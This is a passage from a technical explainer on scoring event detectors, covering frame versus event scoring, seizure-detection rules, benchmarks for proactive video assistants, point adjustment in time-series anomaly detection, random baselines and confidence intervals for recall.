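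One of the 18 relation classes has a single example in the test set. A model's F1 for that class is 0 if it misses the example and 1 if it labels it correctly and raises no false alarms. Because each class makes up one eighteenth of macro-F1, that example can change the score by 5.6 points, which is more than PTR's lead.

On TACRED, PTR beat a third system, RECENT, by one point on micro-F1 and by 17 on macro-F1. The larger macro-F1 gap may reflect a real weakness in RECENT on rare relations. However, Olek (2023), in *About Evaluation of F1 Score for RECENT Relation Extraction System*, found errors in the creators' evaluation of RECENT, and correcting them lowered its published F1 from 75.2% to 65.16%. Harbecke and colleagues ran the creators' code, so their figures for RECENT may contain the same errors.

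Classes missing from the test data can also lower the average F1. *ActivityNarrated* (2026) averages F1 over 23 movement classes and repeats the test on several parts of its data. If a class doesn't occur in one part, its undefined recall counts as zero, so a perfect model would score only 0.87 on a part with three classes missing. Harbecke and colleagues avoid this by averaging only over classes that occur in the test data.

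Harbecke and colleagues also propose a compromise between weighted and macro averages, which weights each class by its number of examples raised to the power of three quarters. In the running example, clicks would have 70% of the weight and scrolls 30%, compared with 75% and 25% in a weighted average of the two. On SemEval, this average puts BERT-EM slightly ahead of PTR, at 88.7% to 88.1%, so PTR's lead depends on giving the class with one sentence the same weight as every other class. Harbecke and colleagues recommend publishing several averages side by side. Adding each class's F1 and number of examples would let readers see which classes account for any disagreement between the averages.

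## Scoring events in continuous time

The scores so far count each window separately. In a continuous recording, an event usually spans many windows, and a detector may flag only some of them. An evaluator can score every window or every whole event, and the two methods can give very different results for the same detector output.

### Frames or events

*Frame scoring* compares the true and predicted labels window by window. *Event scoring* joins neighbouring flagged windows into one alarm and checks whether that alarm overlaps a real event. Suppose the running example covers ten hours, and its 200 event windows form 20 episodes of ten windows each. The detector's 120 true positives and 180 false positives could be arranged in many ways, including these two:

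| Arrangement | Frame F1 | Events found | False alarms per hour | Event F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 episodes found completely, 180 false positives scattered singly | 0.48 | 12 of 20 | 18 | 0.11 |
| 6 windows in a row found in every episode, false positives in 18 runs of ten | 0.48 | 20 of 20 | 1.8 | 0.69 |

Someone who has to respond to each alarm would much prefer the second detector, but both detectors get the same frame scores. Frame scoring also gives long events more weight, as *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events* (2017) points out. A detector that finds one ten-minute event and misses nine one-minute events has a frame recall of 0.53 and an event recall of 0.10.

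Epilepsy researchers have developed detailed rules for event scoring. They look for seizures in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard that scores both frames and events. Frame scores, calculated once per second, show how closely the detector follows the labels. Event scores show how many seizures it missed and how many false alarms it raised, which is what doctors want to know.

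Event scoring has no natural true negatives. An hour without a seizure contains no definite number of "non-seizures", so accuracy and specificity are undefined, but precision, recall and F1 are still defined. Evaluators report false alarms per minute, hour or day instead of the false positive rate. Adding idle time in which the detector raises no alarms lowers this figure, as it does the false positive rate. A detector that never raises an alarm gets the best possible score, zero, so the figure means little without recall.

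### Matching alarms to events

Event scoring needs a rule for deciding which alarms are correct. A common procedure is as follows:

1. Define each event by its start and end, or by a single moment.
2. Add a tolerance, such as five seconds on either side, for imprecise labels and slightly early or late alarms.
3. Pair alarms with events whose tolerance windows they fall in, using each alarm and each event at most once.
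4. Count the pairs as true positives, the leftover alarms as false positives and the leftover events as false negatives.

The evaluator should pair alarms with events using an algorithm that finds the largest possible number of pairs, because pairing each event in turn with its nearest alarm can miss some. Suppose events occur at 10 and 15 seconds, alarms at 7 and 12 seconds, and the tolerance is four seconds. If the program pairs the first event with its nearest alarm, the one at 12 seconds, no remaining alarm is within four seconds of the second event. Pairing 7 with 10 and 12 with 15 matches both events.

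Matching each alarm and event only once matters because detectors often raise several alarms for the same event. Suppose that, in a recording with ten events, a noisy detector finds four, raises five alarms for each, and raises 20 more alarms elsewhere. A quiet detector raises ten alarms, five of them on five different events.

| Treatment of repeated alarms | Noisy detector: TP, FP, FN | Noisy F1 | Quiet F1 |
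|---|---|---|---|
| Each counts as another true positive | 20, 20, 6 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Ignored | 4, 20, 6 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Each counts as a false positive | 4, 36, 6 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Under the first rule, the noisy detector scores best even though it finds fewer events and raises four times as many alarms. The other two rules are both defensible, because a nurse already at the bedside may not mind a second alarm, while a voice assistant that gives the same reminder five times is annoying.

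Under the SzCORE rules, most repeated alarms are not counted separately. An alarm is correct if it overlaps any part of the period from 30 seconds before a seizure to 60 seconds after it. Events less than 90 seconds apart merge into one, and events longer than five minutes split into several. One alarm can detect several seizures, and several alarms on one seizure add no false positives.

The five-minute limit also prevents a single day-long alarm from getting a perfect F1 by overlapping every seizure and producing no false positives. The limit splits that alarm into 288 separate alarms. If the day contained three one-minute seizures, at least 282 of those alarms would be false, and F1 would be about 0.02.

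Accepting any overlap is also lenient about timing, since a detector gets full credit for catching only the last second of a seizure. *MCLF*, a recent paper on a seizure detector, warns that this makes event recall look too good, so it also reports false detections per hour and the delay before each detection. *RobustSeiz* (2026), which tests how well seizure detectors cope with noise, says delay matters because doctors treat a convulsive seizure that lasts five minutes as an emergency. A late alarm can use up the time for treatment and still earn full credit in F1.

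Even studies that use the same matching rules may not be comparable. *RobustSeiz* adds up the counts from all recordings before calculating F1, while the contest in *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (2025) calculates scores for each patient. Adding up the counts gives patients with many seizures or false alarms more influence.

### Fragmented and merged events

Hits, misses and false alarms don't describe every way in which an alarm can fail to fit an event. Ward, Lukowicz and Gellersen (2011), in *Performance metrics for activity recognition*, argued that standard scores hide errors that are common in continuous recordings. They proposed counting these errors separately. A two-minute timeline shows the main types:

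| True events | Detector's output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20 s | 12–23 s | Late start and late end |
| 30–50 s | 30–36 s and 42–50 s | Fragmentation: one event becomes two |
| 60–68 s and 72–80 s | 60–80 s | Merging: two events become one |
| 90–100 s | Nothing | Deletion: a missed event |
| Nothing | 110–115 s | Insertion: a false alarm |

Frame scoring gives a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.68. Event scoring with any overlap gives 0.80 for both, and one-to-one matching gives 0.60 for both. A reader cannot tell from any of these scores that the detector split one event and joined two others. Those errors matter a lot to someone counting repetitions of an exercise, but little to someone adding up total exercise time.

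Ward and colleagues tested their categories on three published experiments and found that they explained results that were ambiguous from precision and recall alone. Recent seizure evaluations take a different approach. Under the SzCORE rules, alarms that are close together are merged before counting, which repairs most fragments, and the final scores are recall, precision, F1 and false alarms per day. These scores are simpler to report, but they don't show how fragmented the original output was.

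### How many events random alarms find

Tolerance windows help random alarms as well as real detectors. Suppose alarms occur at random at an average rate r, and an event has a window of length w. Cut the window into n tiny slices, so that each contains an alarm with probability rw/n. The probability that all the slices are empty is (1 − rw/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rw) as the slices shrink. The probability that at least one alarm hits the window is therefore

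chance recall = 1 − e^(−rw)

At two alarms a minute and a window of ten seconds, rw is 1/3, so random alarms find 28% of events.

| Random alarms per minute | 5-second window | 10-second window | 30-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 8% | 22% |
| 2 | 15% | 28% | 63% |
| 10 | 57% | 81% | 99% |

A recall of 80% may show no skill at all if the detector raises ten alarms a minute. When events are rare, low precision reveals this lack of skill. With 12 events an hour, two random alarms a minute, or 120 an hour, would find 3.4 events on average, for a precision of 2.8% and an F1 of about 0.05.

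Evenly spaced alarms do better than random ones because no two fall in the same window. One alarm every 30 seconds hits a ten-second window a third of the time. One every ten seconds hits every window, while random alarms at that rate hit 63% of them. An evaluator should score evenly spaced alarms too. It is also useful to shift all the detector's alarm times by the same random amount and score them again, which keeps any bursts of alarms intact.

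Seizure prediction researchers have long used the random-alarm formula. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* credits it to Schelter and colleagues and counts a prediction as correct if a seizure follows within a 30-minute period. With that period, one random alarm an hour would give a chance recall of 39%. *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*, a review, notes that an arbitrary algorithm can approach 100% recall if the period is long enough and seizures are frequent enough.

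Counting alarms is not enough when warnings vary in length. In 2008, Snyder and colleagues proposed comparing an algorithm with a random predictor that spends the same share of time under warning. This predictor is the rate-matched baseline from earlier, except that it matches time under warning instead of the number of alarms. *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy* applied this test to three dogs that had 125 seizures between them. A forecast counted as evidence of skill only if it did significantly better than its matched random predictor.

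### Assistants that decide when to speak

Several benchmarks from 2026 test AI assistants that watch live video and speak without being asked a question at that moment. A user might say "tell me when the water boils" and expect the assistant to stay quiet until it does. Silence, the null class, is therefore the right choice for most of the video.

*ProactEgoMem* (Liao, Kokowski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant in smart glasses could notice things worth remembering, such as a running tap or where somebody puts down a hammer. The everyday part of the benchmark has 16 hours of first-person video with 1,242 events. The model decides once per second whether to send a notification. A notification is correct if its content is roughly right and it comes close enough to the right time. Each notification can match only one event.

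Recall reached 79.5%, but precision was mostly in single digits, and the best F1 for notifications was 19.0%. Inkling-Small, the model with the highest recall, had a precision of 1.9% on the same task, which involved noticing signs, labels and other written information. Those figures imply about 11,600 notifications for 278 events. If that task's clips were of average length, the model spoke more than once every two seconds.

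An assistant that sent a notification every second would send 57,600 over the 16 hours. Even if it matched every event, its precision would be only 2.2% and its F1 4.2%. Inkling-Small's F1 on the written-information task was 3.7%, so its high recall is little evidence that it can time notifications well. The recall does show some skill at describing what it sees, because a notification with the wrong content doesn't count as a match.

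Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, built ProAgent, which uses a small model to decide when to speak and a larger one to decide what to say. They compared it with other systems on 200 videos. In the harder of two conditions, each system received only a general role, such as cooking assistant, and had to work out for itself which moments called for a comment:

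| System | F1 for timing | False alarms per minute | PAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 33.5% | 0.18 | 0.512 |
| LiveStar | 32.0% | 7.65 | 0.286 |
| Claude | 27.9% | 1.53 | 0.296 |
| GPT-6 | 25.7% | 1.32 | 0.260 |
| Gemini | 22.6% | 0.82 | 0.255 |
| Dispider | 1.1% | 0.05 | 0.238 |
| Never speaks | 0% | 0 | 0.250 |

ProAgent and LiveStar have almost the same F1, but LiveStar raises over 40 times as many false alarms per minute. Dispider has the fewest false alarms because it hardly ever speaks, even at useful moments. Some false alarms may have been helpful comments, since the reference labels don't cover everything a good assistant might say. The comparison also partly reflects speed. Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini ran as remote services and took about 15 to 20 seconds to start a reply, by which time the moment had sometimes passed.

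PAUC measures how soon the correct information arrives. Within each reply window, the score starts at 0.5 out of 2, then changes to 0, 1 or 2 as a judge rates the replies so far as wrong, partly right or mostly right. An assistant that never speaks keeps the starting value, so it scores 0.25 rather than 0 on the final scale from 0 to 1. Dispider scores below this baseline, at 0.238, and Gemini and GPT-6 score barely above it.

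### Scoring silence separately

*Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 videos, of which 290 contain a total of 555 moments that call for help and 110 require the assistant to stay silent throughout. Recall and F1 are calculated for the moments that call for help, by matching responses to moments one-to-one and checking their content. "Silence success" is the share of the 110 videos requiring silence in which the assistant said nothing. "Full correct" is the share of the other 290 in which it gave all the required help and said nothing else.

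| Assistant | Recall | F1 | Silence success | Full correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of four) | 62.34% | 64.49% | 91.82% | 53.10% |
| MOSS-VL | 5.77% | 7.06% | 82.73% | 4.48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.42% | 5.45% | 93.64% | 3.79% |
| Gander | 1.08% | 2.05% | 99.09% | 2.07% |
| JoyAI | 20.00% | 1.67% | 0% | 0% |
| Never speaks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Gander almost never speaks, while JoyAI speaks almost constantly. JoyAI's recall and F1 imply about 12,700 replies, or 32 per video. It replied on time at 94.6% of the moments that called for help, but most of those replies had the wrong content. If the benchmark had checked only timing, JoyAI's recall would have been higher than the people's.

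Hong and colleagues also tested whether the time windows were too strict. Accepting replies up to ten seconds late raised recall by at most six points, so most failures were not slightly late replies. Reminding the models of their task had a larger effect. With a reminder every five seconds, Gemini's recall rose from 3.4% to 20.5%, but its unwanted replies rose from 0.57 to 5.16 per minute of required silence.

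Song, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, are unusual in running trivial assistants through their own benchmark. They score the content and timing of replies, and the assistant's silence. The silence score falls with each premature or repeated reply and reaches zero when there are as many such replies as events. For most event-based tasks, the overall score is the average of the content score and the harmonic mean of the timing and silence scores.

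A scripted assistant that always spoke got 98.8 out of 100 for timing and 0.0 overall. One that never spoke got 6.5 overall, because silence was correct in 69 of the 1,060 test cases. The best of six scripted assistants got 15.6, higher than three real systems, VideoLLM-online, LiveCC and Flash-VStream, which scored between 14.3 and 14.5. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 44.6 when prompted every second to decide whether to speak, and people scored 53.6.

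The always-speaking script scored zero partly because it got no credit for content. Content makes up half the score on event-based tasks, so a model that talked constantly but answered correctly could still earn half the marks. This helps explain how Qwen3-VL-8B got 34.8 overall with a silence score of only 10.9.

In *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026) penalize repetition more directly. They assign each reply to one event and divide that event's credit by the number of replies assigned to it, so an assistant that speaks 30 times per event gets at most a thirtieth of the credit. In their tests, general-purpose models they had adapted to live video talked too much, while models trained to speak unprompted were often too quiet or too late.

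The two extreme assistants would get these results under the five protocols:

| Protocol | Never speaks | Speaks every second |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | F1 of 0 | Precision at most 2.2%, F1 at most 4.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | F1 of 0, no false alarms, PAUC of 0.25 | With two reply windows a minute, F1 of about 6% and 58 false alarms a minute; PAUC depends on content |
| Hong and colleagues | Recall and F1 of 0, silence success of 100% | Silence success and full correct of 0; recall depends on content |
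| Song and colleagues | 6.5 overall | 0.0 overall for a script with no useful content |
| Cui and colleagues | 0 | Close to 0, because repeated replies share the credit |

Staying silent is easier in some videos than in others, just as some null examples are easier for a detector to reject. Song and colleagues therefore include 53 sets of *near misses*, moments that look like the event but don't complete it. To pass a set, an assistant must respond on time to at least one real event and stay silent at every near miss in the same video. Every model with downloadable weights passed fewer than a third of the sets.

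## Lenient scoring rules that random detectors can win

Anomaly detection in time series means finding stretches of unusual behaviour in measurements such as web traffic or factory sensor readings. Nearly every point is normal, so researchers usually report F1 instead of accuracy. But for years, many of them calculated F1 after a correction that gives a detector credit for points it never flagged. With that correction, a detector that flags points at random can score close to 0.9.

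### Point adjustment

In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018) introduced the correction now called *point adjustment*. They tested a detector on minute-by-minute business figures, such as page views and orders, from a large internet company. Between 0.4% and 1.5% of the points in their three datasets were anomalous.

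An incident can last many minutes, and the staff who handle it don't need a separate alarm for each minute. Xu and colleagues accepted an alarm at any point in the incident "if the delay is not too long". They therefore counted every point in an anomalous segment as detected if the detector flagged at least one of them, and scored points outside the segments as usual.

Their example has ten points, with anomalies at points 3–5 and 8–10. The detector flags points 1, 4, 5 and 6, so two of its four alarms are correct and it finds two of the six anomalous points, for an F1 of 0.40. Point adjustment also counts point 3 as flagged, which raises precision to 0.60, recall to 0.50 and F1 to 0.55.

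The reasoning is sensible, but the rule drops the condition about delay, so an alarm in the last minute of a five-hour incident earns as much credit as one in the first. Xu and colleagues reported the average delay separately. Without that figure, a reader can't tell from an adjusted F1 whether the alarms came in time.

In an illustration from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85. Precision also rises, from 0.75 to 0.92, because the adjustment adds true positives without adding false positives.

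### How random alarms reach an F1 of 0.89

Suppose a detector ignores the data and flags each point with probability q. It misses all L points of a segment with probability (1 − q)^L, so

chance of hitting the segment = 1 − (1 − q)^L

If a random detector flags 1% of points and each anomaly lasts 300 points, it will flag at least one point in about 95% of the anomalies. Point adjustment then counts all 300 points in each of those anomalies as detected, so the detector's adjusted recall is about 0.95.

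Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 points are anomalous. The detector gets credit for about 4,755 of them and raises 950 false alarms among the 95,000 normal points. Its adjusted precision is 4,755 / 5,705 = 0.83, and its adjusted F1 is 0.89. Without the adjustment, it has 50 true positives and an F1 of 0.017.

Random alarms do so well because one lucky alarm earns 300 true positives, while an unlucky one costs a single false positive. Event scoring avoids this mismatch by counting a detected event once and a false alarm once. The longer the anomalies, the worse the mismatch:

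| Length of each anomaly | Share of anomalies hit | Adjusted precision | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1% | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 10 points | 10% | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 100 points | 63% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 300 points | 95% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 points | almost 100% | 0.84 | 0.91 |

In the running example, where the 200 event windows form 20 episodes of ten, point adjustment would raise the F1 of 300 random alarms from 0.024 to about 0.19. The real detector would score between 0.48 and 0.69, depending on how its hits are spread over the episodes. It would still be well ahead, but that lead can disappear when anomalies are long.

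Random detectors also benefit from a common way of choosing the threshold. Xu and colleagues tried every threshold on the test data and reported the best F1. When the scores are random, this search finds the alarm rate that gives the highest F1. For anomalies of 300 points, that rate is close to 1%.

In 2022, Kim and colleagues showed that random scores could match the best published detectors on adjusted F1. Lyu (2026) writes in *Did We Actually Fix It?* that this result reshaped the field. Kim and colleagues also found that an untrained model performed about as well as existing detectors even without point adjustment. Lenient scoring was therefore only part of the problem, because some detectors were no better than a very weak baseline.

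### Stricter versions of point adjustment

Kim and colleagues proposed a fix called *PA%K*, which counts every point in an anomalous segment as detected only if the detector flags at least K% of them. If K is 20, a detector must flag 60 of the 300 points in each anomaly. A detector that flags 1% of points at random would flag three on average, so it gains nothing from the adjustment.

If a random detector raises more alarms, flagging a quarter of all points, it will pass the 20% requirement on nearly every anomaly, but it will also raise 23,750 false alarms, and its F1 will be about 0.29. Lyu found nearly the same result on artificial data, where the best F1 for random scores fell from 0.90 with point adjustment to 0.28 and then 0.18 with PA%K.

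The choice of K is arbitrary, so some researchers calculate F1 for every K from 0 to 100 and report the area under the curve. K = 0 gives the ordinary point-adjusted F1, and K = 100 gives plain F1. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports this area next to plain F1 and point-adjusted F1, so point adjustment is still in use, though no longer on its own.

PA%K also gives up the idea behind point adjustment, that one alarm per incident is enough. If that idea is right, a detector that raises a single prompt alarm per incident is ideal, yet PA%K gives it almost no credit. Other versions of point adjustment try to keep the idea. One counts an anomaly as detected only if an alarm comes within its first k points. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) predicts that this will make high scores much harder to reach by random guessing. It does, but with a limit of ten points, a random detector can still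 reach an F1 of 0.37 in the example above by flagging 9% of points. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) instead reduces the credit for a detection as the alarm's delay grows.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends the *composite F-score* when one warning is enough. This score is the harmonic mean of the share of anomalies hit and the ordinary precision over points. The random detector that flags 1% of points still hits 95% of anomalies, but its precision is now 0.05, so its composite score is 0.095, no more than it would get by flagging everything. Like point adjustment, the composite score counts an anomaly as found after a single alarm, but it does not inflate precision.

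### Three other replacements

Researchers have also proposed scores that work differently from point adjustment. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the definitions of more than twenty measures in one notation. Three families matter most here.

*Range-based* precision and recall give each anomaly a partial score based on whether the detector hit it at all, how much of it the alarms cover, where in the anomaly they fall, and how many fragments they form. The evaluator chooses how to weight these factors, so range-based scores from two papers may not be comparable.

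*Affiliation* scores measure how close alarms are to anomalies. Each anomaly has a zone that extends halfway to its neighbours, and an alarm's precision is the chance that a random point in the zone would be farther from the anomaly. An alarm just outside an anomaly therefore scores almost as well as one inside. But a random alarm is equally likely to be closer or farther than another random point, so its precision averages about 0.5. If there are many random alarms, some will fall near every anomaly, which pushes recall towards 1. Random guessing can therefore get an F1 of about 0.67.

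*Volume under the surface* (VUS) extends the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves. It counts points within a margin around each anomaly as partial events, with less weight further away, and combines the areas for many margin widths. This makes VUS-ROC and VUS-PR less sensitive to labels that start or end slightly too early or late.

### Lyu's stress test

Lyu tested whether random detectors can match real ones on these replacements. The main test used the UCR Anomaly Archive, which contains 250 series with one anomaly each. Half of the series are longer than about 30,000 points, and the median anomaly lasts 101 points. In the median series, 0.34% of points are anomalous.

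There were 12 measures, including point-adjusted F1 as a control. On each series, Lyu ran six real detectors and took the best score on each measure as the standard. The random side had 41 tries per series:

- ten series of independent random numbers
- ten random walks, which drift up and down smoothly
- ten single spikes at random places
- ten trains of regular spikes
- one constant score for every point

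A random detector "matched" the real ones if it reached at least 90% of the best real score. Measures that need a threshold used the best one for each detector, real or random. The table gives the share of series on which this happened with a single try, and with the best of 10 or 41:

| Measure | One try | Best of 10 | Best of 41 | Typical score of one random try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 0.68 |
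| ROC area with a fixed margin | 5% | 27% | 64% | 0.62 |
| ROC area | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.50 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.60 |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% | 0.02 |
| Precision-recall area | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.006 |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.009 |
| PA%K, K = 20 | 1% | 4% | 7% | 0.05 |
| Range-based F1 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 0.009 |

With a single try, random detectors rarely match real ones under any of the replacement rules. The 11% for affiliation F1 is an average over the kinds of random detector, and the most successful kind reached 19%. The best of 41 random tries matches the real detectors on almost every series under affiliation F1 and on most series under the ROC measures. Under point-adjusted F1, it matches them on about 76% of series, so affiliation F1 did worse than the rule it was meant to improve on.

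On the series where random tries matched the real detectors on affiliation F1 or a ROC measure, the best real detector typically scored between 0.97 and 1.00, so the real detectors weren't weak there. One random try typically scored 0.68, close to the 0.67 estimated above.

Lyu then measured how far a detector could misplace an anomaly and still reach 90% of the best real score. The limit was half the anomaly's length for most measures and twice its length for the ROC measures. Under affiliation F1, detectors still reached 90% when they were off by four lengths, the largest error tested. Each series has only one anomaly, so the zone around it is the whole recording, and an alarm 400 points away counts as close in a recording of 30,000. This tolerance is deliberate and may suit data with vague labels, but it lets a lucky detector score nearly as well as a good one.

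### Why ROC measures inflate and precision-recall measures don't

A random walk changes slowly, so it gives all the points of a short anomaly similar scores, and those points land together at a random place in the ranking. About one walk in ten puts them in the top tenth, which gives an ROC area above 0.9. The chance that at least one of ten walks does this is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, close to the 60% that Lyu observed. Independent random numbers almost never reach 0.9, because they scatter the 101 anomalous points throughout the ranking and keep the area near 0.5.

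Ranking the block in the top tenth raises precision much less. In a recording of 30,000 points, up to 3,000 normal points could rank above the 101 anomalous ones, which would make precision only about 3%. For a precision of one half, the block would have to rank among roughly the top 200 points. Random rankings have a precision-recall area near the prevalence on average, and they very rarely score far above it.

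The few matches on precision-recall measures have a different cause. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success on every series, at least one of 41 tries would succeed on about half the series. That happened on only 8%, so the same few series must account for most of the matches. Lyu found that even the real detectors scored close to zero on those series, which made their scores easy to match.

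The exception among the precision-recall measures was the area with a single fixed margin, where the best of 41 random tries matched the real detectors on 52% of series. Lyu attributes this to a low standard, because the real detectors had a median score of only 0.19 on those series. But the most successful random detector was the constant one, and the median score of the best try was 0.51. A straight line from perfect precision at zero recall to the always-event predictor gives an area of about 0.50, so the interpolation error that Davis and Goadrich described may be the real cause.

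### How far the result carries over

Lyu repeated the test on other benchmarks, including spacecraft telemetry (SMAP and MSL), server data (SMD) and a mixed collection (NAB). With one try, random detectors again rarely matched real ones on any replacement. With the best of 41, the results varied:

| Benchmark | Median share of anomalous points | Affiliation F1 | VUS-ROC | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
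| UCR | 0.34% | 98% | 60% | 8% |
| SMAP | 2.1% | 85% | 42% | 5% |
| SMD | 3.3% | 7% | 0% | 4% |
| MSL | 6.6% | 77% | 41% | 9% |
| NAB | 10.0% | 60% | 62% | 25% |

Random tries matched the real detectors no more often under VUS-PR than under VUS-ROC, except on SMD, where they did so slightly more often. The real detectors were strong on SMD, and random tries matched them on fewer than a fifth of the series under every replacement measure except the precision-recall area with a fixed margin, where the share was 32%. On NAB, random tries matched the real detectors on a quarter of the series even under VUS-PR, so no measure was safe on every dataset.

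The best-of-41 figures are an extreme case, because Lyu picked the best try separately for each series. A researcher who tries 41 random seeds and reports the one with the best average over all 250 series would gain far less, since good luck on some series would offset bad luck on others. By a rough calculation, the best average ROC area among 41 random walks would be about 0.54. Picking the best seed inflates scores most in papers that test on a handful of series or tune their detector separately on each. Lyu calls reporting the best seed endemic in machine learning but doesn't measure how common it is.

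### Two studies from 2025

Yang and colleagues compared scores for real and random detectors without picking the best random try. They used artificial data and three public benchmarks, with four real detectors and three kinds of random prediction, and averaged the results:

| Measure | Real detectors | Random predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Precision-recall area | 0.714 | 0.057 |
| VUS-PR | 0.668 | 0.061 |
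| PA%K | 0.741 | 0.077 |
| Composite F-score | 0.694 | 0.092 |
| ROC area | 0.873 | 0.505 |
| VUS-ROC | 0.865 | 0.510 |
| Point-adjusted F1 | 0.842 | 0.433 |
| Affiliation F1 | 0.840 | 0.593 |
| NAB score | 0.297 | 0.293 |

The NAB score, from the benchmark of the same name, gives more credit for early alarms. It hardly separates real detectors from random ones, and affiliation F1 and point-adjusted F1 also do this poorly. Guessing gets an affiliation F1 of 0.60, which a reader might mistake for a fair result.

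Yang and colleagues recommend ROC area for comparing detectors, while Lyu warns against reporting it without a precision-recall measure. Both positions fit the data. Random detectors have an average ROC area of 0.5, far below the 0.87 of real detectors, but individual random tries vary so widely that the best of many can look excellent.

In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) defined nine mathematical properties that a score should have and checked 37 measures against them. For example, a score should rise when a detector finds one more anomaly, and fall when it raises a second alarm for an anomaly it has already found. None of the 37 always falls when a detector repeats an alarm, so none has all nine properties. Plain F1 and point-adjusted F1 have three each, and affiliation F1 has none.

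These counts need careful interpretation because the properties depend on assumptions about the task. Wagner and colleagues assume that the labels are exactly right and that the timing of a false alarm doesn't matter. Affiliation scores are meant for data with inexact labels, so they deliberately take that timing into account. The study also leaves out measures calculated from scores instead of yes-or-no labels, such as ROC area and VUS, so it can't settle the question about ROC and precision-recall.

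All three studies nevertheless find serious faults in point-adjusted F1 and affiliation F1. They also show that a good metric must do more than resist random guesses. PA%K does well in both tests with random detectors, but it lacks most of the nine properties and does not measure how early an alarm comes.

Having all nine properties doesn't guarantee a useful score either, as LARM, a measure Wagner and colleagues designed to have them all, shows. A detector that never raises an alarm scores 0 on LARM. Finding every anomaly adds less than 1 point in total, while each false alarm subtracts at least 2, so a detector that finds every anomaly but raises one false alarm scores below 0. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that the properties permit this, and offer a second version, ALARM, which by default lets each detected anomaly offset two false alarms. A detector then needs a precision of roughly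 one third to outscore one that never raises an alarm, as it would if a miss were twice as bad as a false alarm.

### Testing a scoring rule before adopting it

Anyone adopting a new scoring rule should first use it to score trivial predictors on the real test labels. Artificial labels can hide a problem if their anomalies are shorter than the real ones. With point adjustment, random alarms get an F1 of 0.15 when anomalies last ten points and 0.89 when they last 300.

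The set should include the silent predictor, which exposes the weakness of LARM, and the constant one, which exposes faulty interpolation. It should include random alarms at several rates, with the same search for the best threshold as for the real detector. It should also include smooth random scores, because a test with only independent random numbers would have missed the weakness of ROC area.

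The evaluator should also report how many tries produced each result. If a random detector reaches a given score with probability p, the best of N independent tries reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The same formula gives the chance that random alarms hit a long anomaly. If one random try in 200 reaches the score, the chance that at least one try reaches it is 5% with ten tries and 19% with 41.

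Each random seed, setting or version of the model counts as a try if the team chose among them by test score. A team that reports the best of ten versions should compare it with the best of ten random detectors, also chosen by test score. Or it can choose a version using separate data and test only that one, which counts as a single try.

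## How many events are needed, and what to report

A detector can score well or badly by luck, even if a team tests it only once. The effect of luck depends mainly on the number of events and alarms in the test, and much less on the number of windows.

### Counting the right cases

A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. In the running example, recall is 120 out of 200 events, with an interval of about ±7 percentage points. Precision is 120 out of 300 alarms, with an interval of about ±6 points. Accuracy uses all 10,000 windows, so its interval is only ±0.3 points. Adding the 90,000 idle windows from the drawer would shrink that to ±0.03 points without changing the other two intervals.

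Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates how many cases a test needs. For recall, the cases are true events. The last column adds the number of windows that would contain enough events at a prevalence of 2%:

| True recall | Events for ±10 points | Events for ±5 points | Events for ±2.5 points | Windows for ±5 points |
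|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 78 | 320 | 1,288 | 16,000 |
| 0.80 | 61 | 245 | 983 | 12,250 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 145 | 562 | 7,250 |
| 0.95 | 31 | 93 | 314 | 4,650 |

Halving the width takes roughly four times as many events. At a prevalence of 0.1%, every figure in the last column would be twenty times larger. For precision, the same counts apply to alarms instead of events.

### Which interval to use

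The textbook method, the *Wald interval*, gives a 95% interval of p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured share and n is the number of cases. It works well enough for the running example but fails when cases are few or the share is close to 0 or 1. In Anglin's simulations with 20 events and a true recall of 0.95, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 66% of the time.

A detector with a recall of 0.95 finds all 20 events in 36% of tests. The measured recall is then 1, so p(1 − p) is 0 and the interval has zero width. The plain *bootstrap* draws cases from the test at random with replacement and recalculates the score many times. It fails in the same way, because every event it can draw is a hit and the recalculated recall is always 1.

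The *Wilson interval* avoids this. For X successes in n cases, with z = 1.96, it is

(X + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z × √(X(n − X)/n + z²/4) / (n + z²)

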